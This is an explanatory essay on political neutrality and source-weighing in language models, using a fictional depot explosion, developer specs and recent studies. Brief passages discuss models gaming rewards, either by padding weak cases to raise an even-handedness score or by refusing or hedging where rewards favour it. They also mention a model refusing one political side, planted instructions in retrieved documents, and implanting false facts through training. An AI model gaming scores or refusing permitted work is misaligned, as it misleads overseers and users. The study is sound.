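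| Uniform neutrality | Give much the same answer whatever background data comes with the question | Everyone gets 31, if the model is right |
| Reflective neutrality | Give each user a model that shares their bias | Government supporters read 60 and rebel supporters read 12 |
| System transparency | Disclose the model's overall bias | The user knows to be careful but not how many died |
| Neutrality through diversity | Have many models with different biases | Users who compare several models may find 31 |

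Uniform neutrality is the most useful here, though a model could satisfy it by giving everyone the same wrong number. Reasonable pluralism works if "reasonable" excludes figures that the evidence has ruled out, but the term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who left it vague. Reflective neutrality might suit people who want a like-minded companion, but it would give people with different views different facts.

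Fisher and colleagues also warn that a model pursuing neutrality may have to include poor information when one side's information is worse than the other's. This is the problem with giving the two village accusations the same wording.

### What developers promise

OpenAI publishes rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that models should not steer users with an agenda, but that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. In an earlier version, users could change the rule to take an objective point of view, according to a list in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Being able to change that rule is useful to someone who wants a campaign speech.

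OpenAI is stricter with itself. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. System messages are standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the conversation, and users normally can't see them. The promise doesn't cover a chatbot that a ministry builds on an OpenAI model.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude draws on all three standards. Anthropic wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy, which is a standard of approval, but it wants them to do so "rightly", and approval alone can't guarantee that. Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints if asked, which is a form of symmetry. It should also be factually accurate on sensitive topics and try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus.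 Anthropic considers it "epistemic cowardice" and a breach of honesty to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

Accuracy has priority over balance in at least one respect, because a business can switch off Claude's balanced perspectives but can't have it give users false information that could deceive them. Deciding when there is an empirical consensus is harder. If the government still insists on 60 deaths a year after investigators published 31 names, Claude has to judge whether one ministry's dissent is enough to keep the question open.

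Anthropic also built a test of symmetry, which it calls even-handedness. Anthropic says the test uses pairs of prompts from opposing sides of 150 American political topics and scores whether a model helps both sides equally well. In an example from eWeek's *Anthropic*, one prompt asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare, and the other asks it to argue that the act weakens healthcare. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic has an interest in the results, but it published them even though two rivals beat its own model.

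The test suits requests for persuasion better than requests for facts. One of its standard prompts is a request for research that supports a position. If nineteen good studies support one side and one weak study supports the other, an accurate model will give a longer and firmer answer for the first side. A judge who looks only for equal help would give the model a lower score, and the model could raise that score by padding the weak case.

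Stray and colleagues object that developers' tests use no human raters and consider only the American left and right. Many of their own participants took liberal positions on some issues and conservative positions on others.

### Who gets to define the truth

A US executive order of July 2025 limits federal purchases of language models to those that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Under the order, truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. That would be a good rule for the first morning after the depot explosion. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

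The order's idea of bias is more troubling. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* points out that it is broad and includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. These concepts carry political judgements, but they also involve facts researchers can test, for instance by sending employers matching job applications under different names and counting the replies. A company that wants federal contracts may prefer its model to play down such results. If the depot's government bought chatbots on similar terms and classed the munitions-store account as ideology, a chatbot would have to leave that account out to count as neutral.

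The approval study found that most default answers lean liberal on questions of value. A defender of the order can cite that lean and add that any buyer may set conditions. But the study doesn't show that the models get facts wrong, so it is a poor reason to treat particular findings as suspect.

The opposite criticism is that developers already have this power. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The version released the next day named low birth rates instead. The question is mostly about values, but an owner who can change that answer overnight can also change factual answers, such as the death toll the model reports for a war.

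Brookings tested mainstream chatbots with political quizzes, which are a crude measure. Grok moved right on one quiz but came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other. Brookings found no sign that the other chatbots had moved right in response to politics in Washington.

Written rules attract the same criticism as sudden edits. An article in Lawfare, an online law and security publication, describes the values in Anthropic's constitution as those of Western, educated, rich democracies. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that constitutional language may obscure where power over a model's behaviour lies. Anthropic concedes in the constitution that its aims are not fully neutral between ethical positions. Outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with published rules, but the company still writes those rules.

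Both criticisms can be right, since a government's abuse of this power wouldn't make a company's use of it safe, or the reverse. A useful test is whether a rule specifies a method or a conclusion. "Prefer death tolls that come with names opponents can check" is a method that could help either side in the depot dispute, while "Treat the munitions-store account as propaganda" is a conclusion that can help only the government.

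A product can also be biased when its owner advertises it as neutral. Musk's company launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) used four models to check both encyclopedias' articles about 1,394 politicians for bias. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased. Overall, the models rated 39% of its articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's.

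The judges disagreed widely about how much bias there was, although they all used the same written definition of neutrality. DeepSeek rated 86.9% of the articles neutral and Claude only 25%. The judges also assessed each article on its own, so they could have mistaken an accurate account of a politician's crimes for bias against the politician.

### Verdicts against one's own side

A model that follows the evidence will sometimes tell people that their side is wrong. If people stopped listening whenever they heard this, being accurate would do little good, and the case for seeking their approval instead would be stronger.

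In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested two fact-checking chatbots, both built on GPT 5.1, with 705 Americans. One chatbot searched left-leaning outlets and wrote from a left-leaning perspective, and the other searched right-leaning outlets and wrote from a right-leaning perspective. Both also cited fact-checking organisations where possible. Participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each with a chatbot, and rated it again. In one experiment they used both chatbots in turn, and in the other they chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

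| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Used both chatbots | Chose a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

The chatbot's politics made little difference. When a true headline was politically distant from a participant, a chatbot that also seemed distant raised trust less than one that seemed closer to the middle, but this pattern didn't appear for false headlines. However, in the experiment where people chose a chatbot, their trust in a false headline fell less if the headline suited their side.

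People seem willing to accept correction from the other side's chatbot, at least when researchers pay them to consult it and ask for a new rating immediately afterward. No group rated the headlines twice without seeing a verdict, so some of the change may come from participants doing what they thought the researchers expected.

Participants also accepted the chatbots' mistakes. By the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that recognised 90% of true headlines and called the rest false would raise trust in a true headline by about 0.74 on average, while one that recognised only half wouldn't raise it at all. Even an honest verdict of "unverifiable" may lower trust in a true claim, though the two experiments' results differ on this.

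When participants could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. Something similar may be happening on the social network X, where users can ask the chatbots Grok or Perplexity to check a post. Preliminary research by Renault, Mosleh and Rand found growing demand for such checks among supporters of both parties. Republicans tended to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity. The arrival of the two chatbots also coincided with less use of Community Notes, a system in which users attach corrections to posts.

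So partisans may be more likely to avoid an unwelcome verdict than to reject one they have read. This did limited harm in the experiments, because the right-leaning chatbot still labelled 80% to 91% of headlines correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning one. Chatbots that don't have to consult fact-checkers could differ much more. A rebel supporter who asks only the rebels' chatbot about the depot may never see the list of 31 names.

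## Training a model to weigh sources

Prompting models to weigh sources better has had mixed results. A rule about track records helped two Qwen models but did not help a smaller one, and a checklist for spotting impossible statistics made some models distrust valid statistics too. Training changes the model's weights, so a skill learned that way might not depend on a prompt.

The argument that developers could train this skill has five premises:

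1. Developers can specify the skill without stating who is right in any political dispute.
2. There are labels (the right answers used in training) that don't depend on an authority one side rejects.
3. A model that learns the skill on some disputes will apply it to new ones.
4. A model can't earn a high reward by hedging.
5. The graders, human or machine, don't favour a side.

If the labels or the graders are partisan, training would teach the model one side's conclusions as if they were good judgement. If training rewards hedging, it would teach false balance. And if the skill doesn't generalize, the model could reproduce the answers to disputes it was trained on but would be no better at assessing new ones.

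### Rules instead of verdicts

Without naming any party or war, a specification could tell a model to trace reports to their origin and check whether a source's earlier claims of the same kind turned out to be true. It could also require the model to estimate how likely the source would be to make this claim if it were false, and to express no more confidence than the result justifies.

Some published specifications already work this way. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) uses a grid to score the sources that models cite by type and subject. For questions about code, developer forums get a 5 and personal blogs a 2. A company's own documentation gets a 3, because it is authoritative about the company's products but may not apply to others. A similar grid for wars would be riskier. If it ranked ministries above hospital clerks, it would favour the government's account of the depot before anyone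 had looked at the evidence.

A rule can also sound neutral and still be wrong. *EvidenceRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that stick to the retrieved evidence, and assumes that this evidence is reliable. That assumption may suit a hospital's own records, but if a model trained this way retrieved forty copies of the government's announcement, its training would favor repeating the figure of 60.

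A good specification must therefore include cases where the model should reject what it reads. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as an open question which authority a model should follow when authorities conflict, and proposes testing this with matched versions of the same question. One version supplies a verified update, another a plausible but false update, and a third too little evidence to decide. The tester counts how often the model changes its answer when it should and how often it does so when it shouldn't. The second count is needed because a model that always accepts the last thing it read would do well on the first.

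So the skill can probably be specified without verdicts. It is harder to find enough cases where the right answer is known.

### Where the labels could come from

The easiest labels to get come from a single rating service. Ceron and colleagues, for example, used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to score the sources that models retrieved. They note that the service covers only Western sources. Training on such ratings would teach a model to agree with one organisation. There are at least four alternatives.

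| Source of labels | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes settled later | Show the model only the early reports and score it against what courts or records later established | Settled disputes are unusual, and the losing side may reject the court |
| Invented worlds | The designer decides what happened and how often each source errs | Real sources behave in less orderly ways |
| Raters from opposed sides | Keep only the labels that both sides accept | The raters may share a mistake, or agree on very little |
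| Swapped pairs | Require the same answer when only the parties' names change | The answer may be consistent and wrong |

The downing of flight MH17 could be a training item of the first kind. The model would see the rival claims made in July 2014 and be scored against the launch site that judges identified in 2022. The model has probably read about the verdict, so the designer would have to disguise the names, dates and places. Russia also rejects the verdict. Labels are safer when opponents can check them directly, as with a list of the dead, or when the losing side has conceded the point.

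A model trained on settled disputes can learn the wrong lesson even when every label is right. If one side lied in nine of the ten settled cases from a war, the model could score well by learning to distrust that side, and it would then misjudge the tenth case. Adding a copy of each item with the two sides' names swapped would remove this shortcut.

Invented worlds avoid the quarrel over courts because nobody has a stake in an imaginary explosion. A designer can also calculate the right probability exactly, which nobody can do for a real war. But the designer has to state or simulate how often each source errs, and in real disputes finding that out takes most of the effort.

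Raters from opposing sides are more useful for judging evidence than for judging what happened. Government and rebel supporters will rarely agree about who blew up a depot, but they might agree that forty web pages copied one announcement, especially if someone hides the names first.

### The depot as a swapped pair

A designer could turn the depot into a training item by writing the accuser's record into the question:

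> A fuel depot explodes in a government-held town. The government says a rebel drone hit it. In the past, the government has blamed a drone for 90% of the explosions that drones caused and 10% of the explosions that something else caused. Before the announcement, the chance that a drone caused this explosion was 50%. What is it now?

The likelihood ratio is 9, so the answer is 90%. In the swapped version, the town is rebel-held, the rebels blame a government drone, and the record belongs to the rebels. The answer is still 90%. The designer can then write the same two versions with a worse record.

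| Accuser | Blames a drone when there was one | Blames a drone when there wasn't | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Rebels | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| Government | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Rebels | 90% | 60% | 60% |

Equal treatment is right only when the sources' records are equally good. If the government has a good record and the rebels have a bad one, a reward for treating them equally would push the model toward 75% for both, which is 15 points too low for the government and too high for the rebels by the same amount.

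A designer who swaps "government" and "rebels" in a real news article, and penalises any change in the answer, may be penalising the model for using what it has learned about each side's record. To avoid this, the designer has to either include those records in the item or use invented names that the model has no information about.

Swapped pairs also can't show whether an answer is right, since a model that replied "50%" to everything would pass all of them. When the designer knows the right answer, scoring both versions against it already rewards equal treatment. Pairs are therefore most useful for real disputes that nobody has settled.

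The same method works for other details that shouldn't matter, such as what the user hopes to hear. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested this in data analysis by keeping the data the same and adding hints about the result the user wanted. The models that were most accurate with neutral prompts were often the most likely to shift their estimates toward that result. So training for accuracy on neutral questions might not be enough. Some training items should come from a user who supports the government and others from a user who supports the rebels.

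### Political Consistency Training

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, trained a model on paired topics in American politics to reduce what they call covert political bias, meaning differences in treatment that a reader can't see in any single answer. In their example, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when they asked it to attack Christianity, but when they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to attack the religion as a whole and offered narrower criticisms.

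Their taxonomy has 38 techniques in seven categories, including most of the ways that true sentences can take a side.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Information selection | Describing a policy's costs but not its benefits |
| Framing and emphasis | Burying an awkward fact in the middle of a paragraph |
| Linguistic manipulation | Writing "the regime" for one government and "the government" for another |
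| Agency and causality | Naming the culprit only when the other side is to blame |
| Sourcing and authority | Calling one source a respected analyst and another a partisan blogger |
| Rhetorical deflection | Answering a criticism by pointing to the other side's faults |
| Epistemic double standards | Demanding proof from one side and taking the other at its word |

To measure the bias, the researchers paired 50 left-coded topics with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked models to describe each topic as good, bad, right and wrong, using five wordings of each request, for a total of 1,000 pairs of prompts. One model judge scored both answers together on how evenly they treated the two topics (Sentiment Consistency). Another scored each answer separately on how directly it helped (Helpfulness Consistency).

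The second name is misleading because that score averages the two sides instead of comparing them. A model that fully helped the left and refused the right would get 50%, the same as a model that half-helped both.

For training, the researchers started from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues and wrote 500 prompts of each kind. Prompts of the form "Tell me how good X is" or "Tell me how bad X is" earned a reward for helpfulness alone, from −4 for a refusal to 2 for a direct and thoughtful answer. Prompts of the form "Tell me about X" earned a reward for balance and helpfulness together. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. It then judged where the trained model's answer fell between these two anchors, and the researchers multiplied two sets of points:

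reward = balance points × helpfulness points

| Answer | Balance points | Helpfulness points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the points discourages fence-sitting. If the researchers had added them, a fence-sitting answer would have scored 5 out of 7. With multiplication, it scores 4 out of 12, less than a substantive answer with a slight slant.

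They trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, and had GPT-5.5 score the results so that the training judge wasn't grading its own pupil.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
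| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

These are large gains for about 1,000 prompts. Under three other judges, the trained model's Sentiment Consistency was 45% to 60%, still well above the untrained model's 17% to 23%. Its score also rose from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, whose prompts are worded quite differently. By comparison, adding Anthropic's even-handedness instructions to Claude Opus 4.7 raised its Sentiment Consistency to 50.8% but lowered its Helpfulness Consistency to 52.4%.

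### What consistency training leaves untested

Phan and colleagues did not test whether the trained model is accurate when the evidence favours one side. They argue that their method affects only the contested gap between left-wing and right-wing framings and leaves consensus positions alone, and their taxonomy counts false balance as a form of bias. But the reward is highest at the midpoint between two slanted answers, even when one of them is closer to the truth.

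Suppose a developer applied the method to the depot, with one anchor slanted toward the government and one toward the rebels. On the first morning, the midpoint would be a reasonable target. Once investigators had proved that a rebel drone hit the depot, an accurate answer would look closer to the government's anchor. Its reward could fall from 12 to 6 or even 3, so the model would earn more by being vague about the drone.

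Even some of the 50 test pairs raise this problem. One pair is the Guardian and the Daily Mail, and one of the wordings asks for evidence that each paper is good. If the Guardian's reporting has been more accurate, an honest model would find more evidence for it and could lose points for inconsistency.

A developer could reduce the danger by making both anchors state the same established facts, so that they differ only in wording and emphasis. The midpoint would then be a target only for framing. Someone would still have to decide which facts were established, so the method can't replace evidence-based labels.

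It's also unclear how widely the method applies, because its topics are American or Western and each conversation has only one turn. It doesn't show, for example, how the model would treat two armies in an unfamiliar war.

### Rewards for hedging and for overconfidence

A developer could avoid rewarding noncommittal answers by rewarding only correct ones, but this can cause false certainty. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, showed how this happens in a puzzle world where they knew the ideal answer exactly. They trained tiny language models from scratch on 9 million games. In a typical game, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but a few chests have changed and open only with a hammer. When the key fails, the player can't tell whether it jammed or the chest has changed.

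If 5% of chests have changed, Bayes' rule gives the ideal belief after k failures:

belief that the chest has changed = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2ᵏ)

The researchers compared this belief with the models' probability of trying the hammer, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded opening the chest.

| Failures of the key | Ideal belief | Hammer, before | Hammer, after |
|---|---|---|---|
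| 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% |

The models began almost perfectly calibrated. Training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between them and the best possible play, but their probabilities moved away from the ideal belief in both directions. That is fine for someone who only has to pick a tool, but a chatbot trained in the same way to pick the true account of an explosion might sound 77% sure when the evidence supports 57%.

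The remedy is to reward the probability the model states, for example with a rule that statisticians call the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (stated probability − outcome)²

Suppose a model's score is 1 minus the squared difference between the probability it states and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it turns out false. When the evidence supports a probability of 0.9, a model that states 0.9 scores 0.91 on average, while one that hedges at 0.5 scores 0.75. When the evidence is evenly split, stating 0.5 scores 0.75 and stating 0.9 averages only 0.59. Hedging at 0.5 therefore gives the highest average score only when the evidence is balanced.

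In theory, this satisfies the premise about hedging, but it works only for claims whose outcome eventually becomes known. A model could also report a probability of 0.9 to the grader and then write a paragraph full of "some say". To prevent that, the reward could depend on the probability that a separate reader infers from the prose.

A reward can easily leave a gap, as a test with retrieved documents shows. In *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on questions whose search results mixed good evidence with false summaries, outdated facts and planted instructions. The model scored 1 for a correct and complete answer that adopted none of the bad material, −1 for adopting any of it or not searching, and 0 for a wrong answer or needless refusal.

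Under this rule, refusing scores better than attempting an answer whenever the model is more likely to adopt bad material than to succeed. On the test questions, the untrained model fully succeeded 22% of the time and adopted bad material 73% of the time, so it averaged about −0.5, whereas refusing everything would have scored close to 0. The model didn't learn to refuse everything during training, perhaps because it refused less than 1% of the time to begin with and so had little chance to learn that refusing scored better.

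### Whether the skill carries over

The puzzle experiment gives some reason to expect a general skill. The researchers tested nine rules, each linking an obstacle to its usual tool, and made early switching rare in the training games. In 138 of 210 training runs, the model learned to switch on none of the rules. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs, and on some of them in only 19. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one rule during reinforcement learning, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had apparently learned to try the other tool after a failure, whatever the tool was.

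But all nine rules have the same structure, while the disputes in a war vary in structure. The experiment also suggests that training might fail because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already tries. When the right switch appeared in at most 1 of 232 decisions in the training games, none of 90 runs learned it, and the model became even less likely to switch. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it when the rate was 1 in 232.

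Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict whether training would succeed by counting the groups of attempts in which the right action would win at least once. A training run with about 35 such groups had an even chance of succeeding. They didn't test larger models, but if the same holds for them, a developer should first check how often a model believes a lone clerk over forty websites. If it almost never does, the model would need to train on many more such disputes, or imitate worked examples first.

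The gains have been small with messier material. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the share of fully successful answers rose from 22.5% to 25.5% when simple matching rules set the reward, and to 26.5% when another model judged the answers. Neither gain was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The model already gave the correct answer 85% of the time, so the main difficulty was leaving out the bad material. The success rates may understate the model's performance, because the scoring also counted bad phrases that appeared only in its reasoning. The researchers ran each version of the training once, on a model with 4 billion weights, so a bigger effort might do better.

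An older approach attaches labels to the documents. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, trained models on about 15,000 examples in which each document was labeled as having high, medium or low credibility. GPT-3.5 was given the right answers and wrote explanations that referred to the labels, and the models learned to write similar ones. In one test, at least half of the news articles supplied with each question were fake and labeled low. An ordinary Mistral model scored 0.20 without labels and 0.32 with them, while one trained by this method scored 0.61. Labels alone didn't reliably help, and they lowered Llama 2 70B's score from 0.43 to 0.28.

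The training labels described only how relevant a document was, so the models had generalized to following a new kind of label. They had not learned to produce labels themselves, though. The researchers could label the fake articles correctly because they had made them, but in a real dispute people disagree about which labels are correct.

In the test, Pan and colleagues also merged different things in one label:

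credibility = the lower of (relevance, reduced for age) and source reliability

An honest but outdated report and a fresh lie could both be rated "low", which loses the distinction the Admiralty code was designed to keep. *AuthorityBench* (2026) describes later methods that reduce a source's weight because of a score assigned in advance or because it disagrees with other sources. The second kind could penalise the hospital clerk, who contradicts forty websites, for being the only source that isn't copying.

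Developers probably can't leave this skill to ordinary training either. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) raised the hope that models learn such trust on their own. *Believe It or Not* (2025) looked for this effect while training models on made-up documents to implant false facts, and found that changing the people and institutions behind a claim made little difference to how well a model absorbed it.

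### Graders with a side

People disagree about which judges are neutral, and models used as judges have tendencies of their own. When Eldifrawi and colleagues asked a Llama model to rate the Bluegrass Institute, an American think tank, the model gave it a low rating because of its "clear ideological bias", although Media Bias/Fact Check rates the institute's credibility as high. A model that graded answers this way during training would teach other models to treat a political leaning as evidence of error.

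Models can also differ in how well they imitate each side. Phan and colleagues compared four models before choosing Gemini to write their anchors. Gemini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 produced clearly different left-wing and right-wing answers for at least 97% of topics, but GPT-5.5 did so for only 45%. In about 2% of cases, GPT-5.5 refused to slant its answer to the right or gave one that leaned left. A developer who used GPT-5.5 to write the anchors without checking would have trained a model toward a poorly placed midpoint.

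In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues tried to build better graders from human expertise. They work at or with Forum AI, the startup whose figures on state media Anthropic asked to check. With a bipartisan advisory board, they interviewed experts in fields such as intelligence, journalism and law, and turned the experts' reasoning into written standards. Other experts used the standards to label examples, and the researchers refined a model judge until its labels matched the experts' labels.

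The judge's rules cover method rather than conclusions. For sources, it classifies each one as primary, scholarly, think tank, journalistic, commercial or informal, and flags state-controlled outlets. For neutrality, it first classifies the user's request. A user who asks for a one-sided speech should get one, while an answer to a loaded question should correct the false premise without overcorrecting. Treating a strong claim and a weak one as equals counts as a failure.

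The table shows how well two experts agreed with each other and how well the judge matched the experts' final labels. On the agreement scale, 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. F1 is high only if the judge finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms.

| Task | Agreement between experts | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| State-controlled outlet | 0.69 | 0.97 |
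| Neutral answer or not | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

The researchers then asked two AI coding agents to write their own standards for source quality, without the experts' help. The expert-based judge scored 0.79 at spotting sources the experts considered bad, on a scale where 0 is chance. The two agents scored 0.03 and 0.30. The researchers conclude that a capable model can't replace the experts. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because "bad" meant belonging to categories that the experts had defined and the agents had never seen. The low scores show that models don't arrive at the experts' standards by themselves, which doesn't mean the models' standards are worse.

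Goldfarb and colleagues also acknowledge that expert consensus is not the same as truth, and that another panel might set different standards. They haven't yet validated their judge of factual accuracy, which would matter most in a dispute over a death toll.

Before using any grader, a developer could have it score an answer about the depot, then the same answer with the parties' names and records swapped. If the scores differ, the names are affecting its scores. This test wouldn't catch a grader that is wrong about both sides, but it is easy to run and doesn't require agreement about who is right.

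### Vigilance outside the model

The most successful attempt to make recent models more wary of bad advice involves no training. The program by Robinson and colleagues recovered much of the performance that six models had lost to misleading advisers. It works around the model's habits by asking the model three questions separately. The first is which action the adviser recommends. The second, which leaves out the adviser's words, is how good that action is on a scale from −1 to 1. The third is what the model would do with no advice. Ordinary code then combines the answers.

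The code starts with a trust of 0.5 in the adviser and raises or lowers it after each rating v:

new trust = old trust + 0.5 × |v| × (updated belief that the adviser is helpful − old trust)

The program follows the adviser over the model's own choice only when trust exceeds an estimate of the model's skill at the task. A reasonable estimate is 0.7, because the models solved roughly 70% of the tasks unaided. With honest advice, the models' average rating was 0.54, which raises trust only to about 0.57. In a task with a single decision, the program would follow the adviser only if the rating exceeded about 0.89. It therefore mostly returns the model's own choice, which is why it protects against misleading advisers but gives up much of the benefit of honest ones.

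That policy is sensible for a model that can judge the task itself. It helps less with a distant war, where a model's guess about the death toll is worth little without advice. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too trusting. If so, rewarding a model for acting on its own ratings could help, but they didn't try it.

### Admiralty grades and what the user sees

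No published study appears to have trained a language model on Admiralty grades, but at least one person has tried prompting models with them. *Admiralty System for CTI*, by the GitHub user tsale, is an instruction file for grading reports about hackers, published without test results. It belongs to a collection that SkillsMP, a catalogue of such files, lists as updated in May 2026.

Its instructions are good. The model has to grade the source and the claim separately, judge a source only by its record on the topic at hand, and count two reports based on the same data as one. It should give an F or a 6 rather than guess, write a reason for each grade, and consider at least two rival explanations. In one example, a day-old account offering 560 million stolen customer records for sale gets F6. When an established hacker repeats the claim and adds details of the files' size, the grade is B3.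 A security company that repeats a claim doesn't raise the original source's grade.

No one knows whether models follow these instructions. US Army captains had the code explained to them, and most still couldn't keep the two grades separate. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists as an open research question how to verify that a model meets the standards of American intelligence analysis. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) found no system that had fully shown it could trace every claim, report disagreements between sources and state well-calibrated confidence, with an analyst checking the result.

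Even without special training, a chatbot could show its grades to the user. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes that the best practice for human experts is to present the evidence of a source's reliability and explain disagreements to readers. For the depot, the chatbot could add a few lines under its answer:

> The government press office is usually right about time and place, but it overstated the toll in six of eight earlier explosions, and no list of names supports its figure of 60. The hospital clerk has no known track record and hasn't said how the count of 31 was made. The forty news sites all repeat the government's figure.

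These lines are more useful than "C4" and "F4", which few users would understand. A government supporter who thinks the record is wrong can say which of the eight explosions the chatbot has misjudged, and others can check. It is much harder to argue with an answer that only sounds sceptical. The lines would also help people, including researchers who collect thousands of such answers, compare how a chatbot treats the two sides.

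Models may be weakest at giving reasons. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) tested how well models annotate the sources in news stories. Every model did well at identifying a source's type, name and title, but none scored above 56% on the justification for a source. A wrong reason stated confidently could mislead a user more than no reason.

The displayed grades may also have little effect on the answer. In earlier experiments, several models identified the better source but didn't rely on it, and some rated one source as more trustworthy but chose the other's facts. A developer can check for this by changing a grade and asking again. If the record now shows that the government overstated only one toll in eight, the chatbot's estimate for the depot should move toward 60. If the estimate stays the same, the chatbot isn't using the record it displays.
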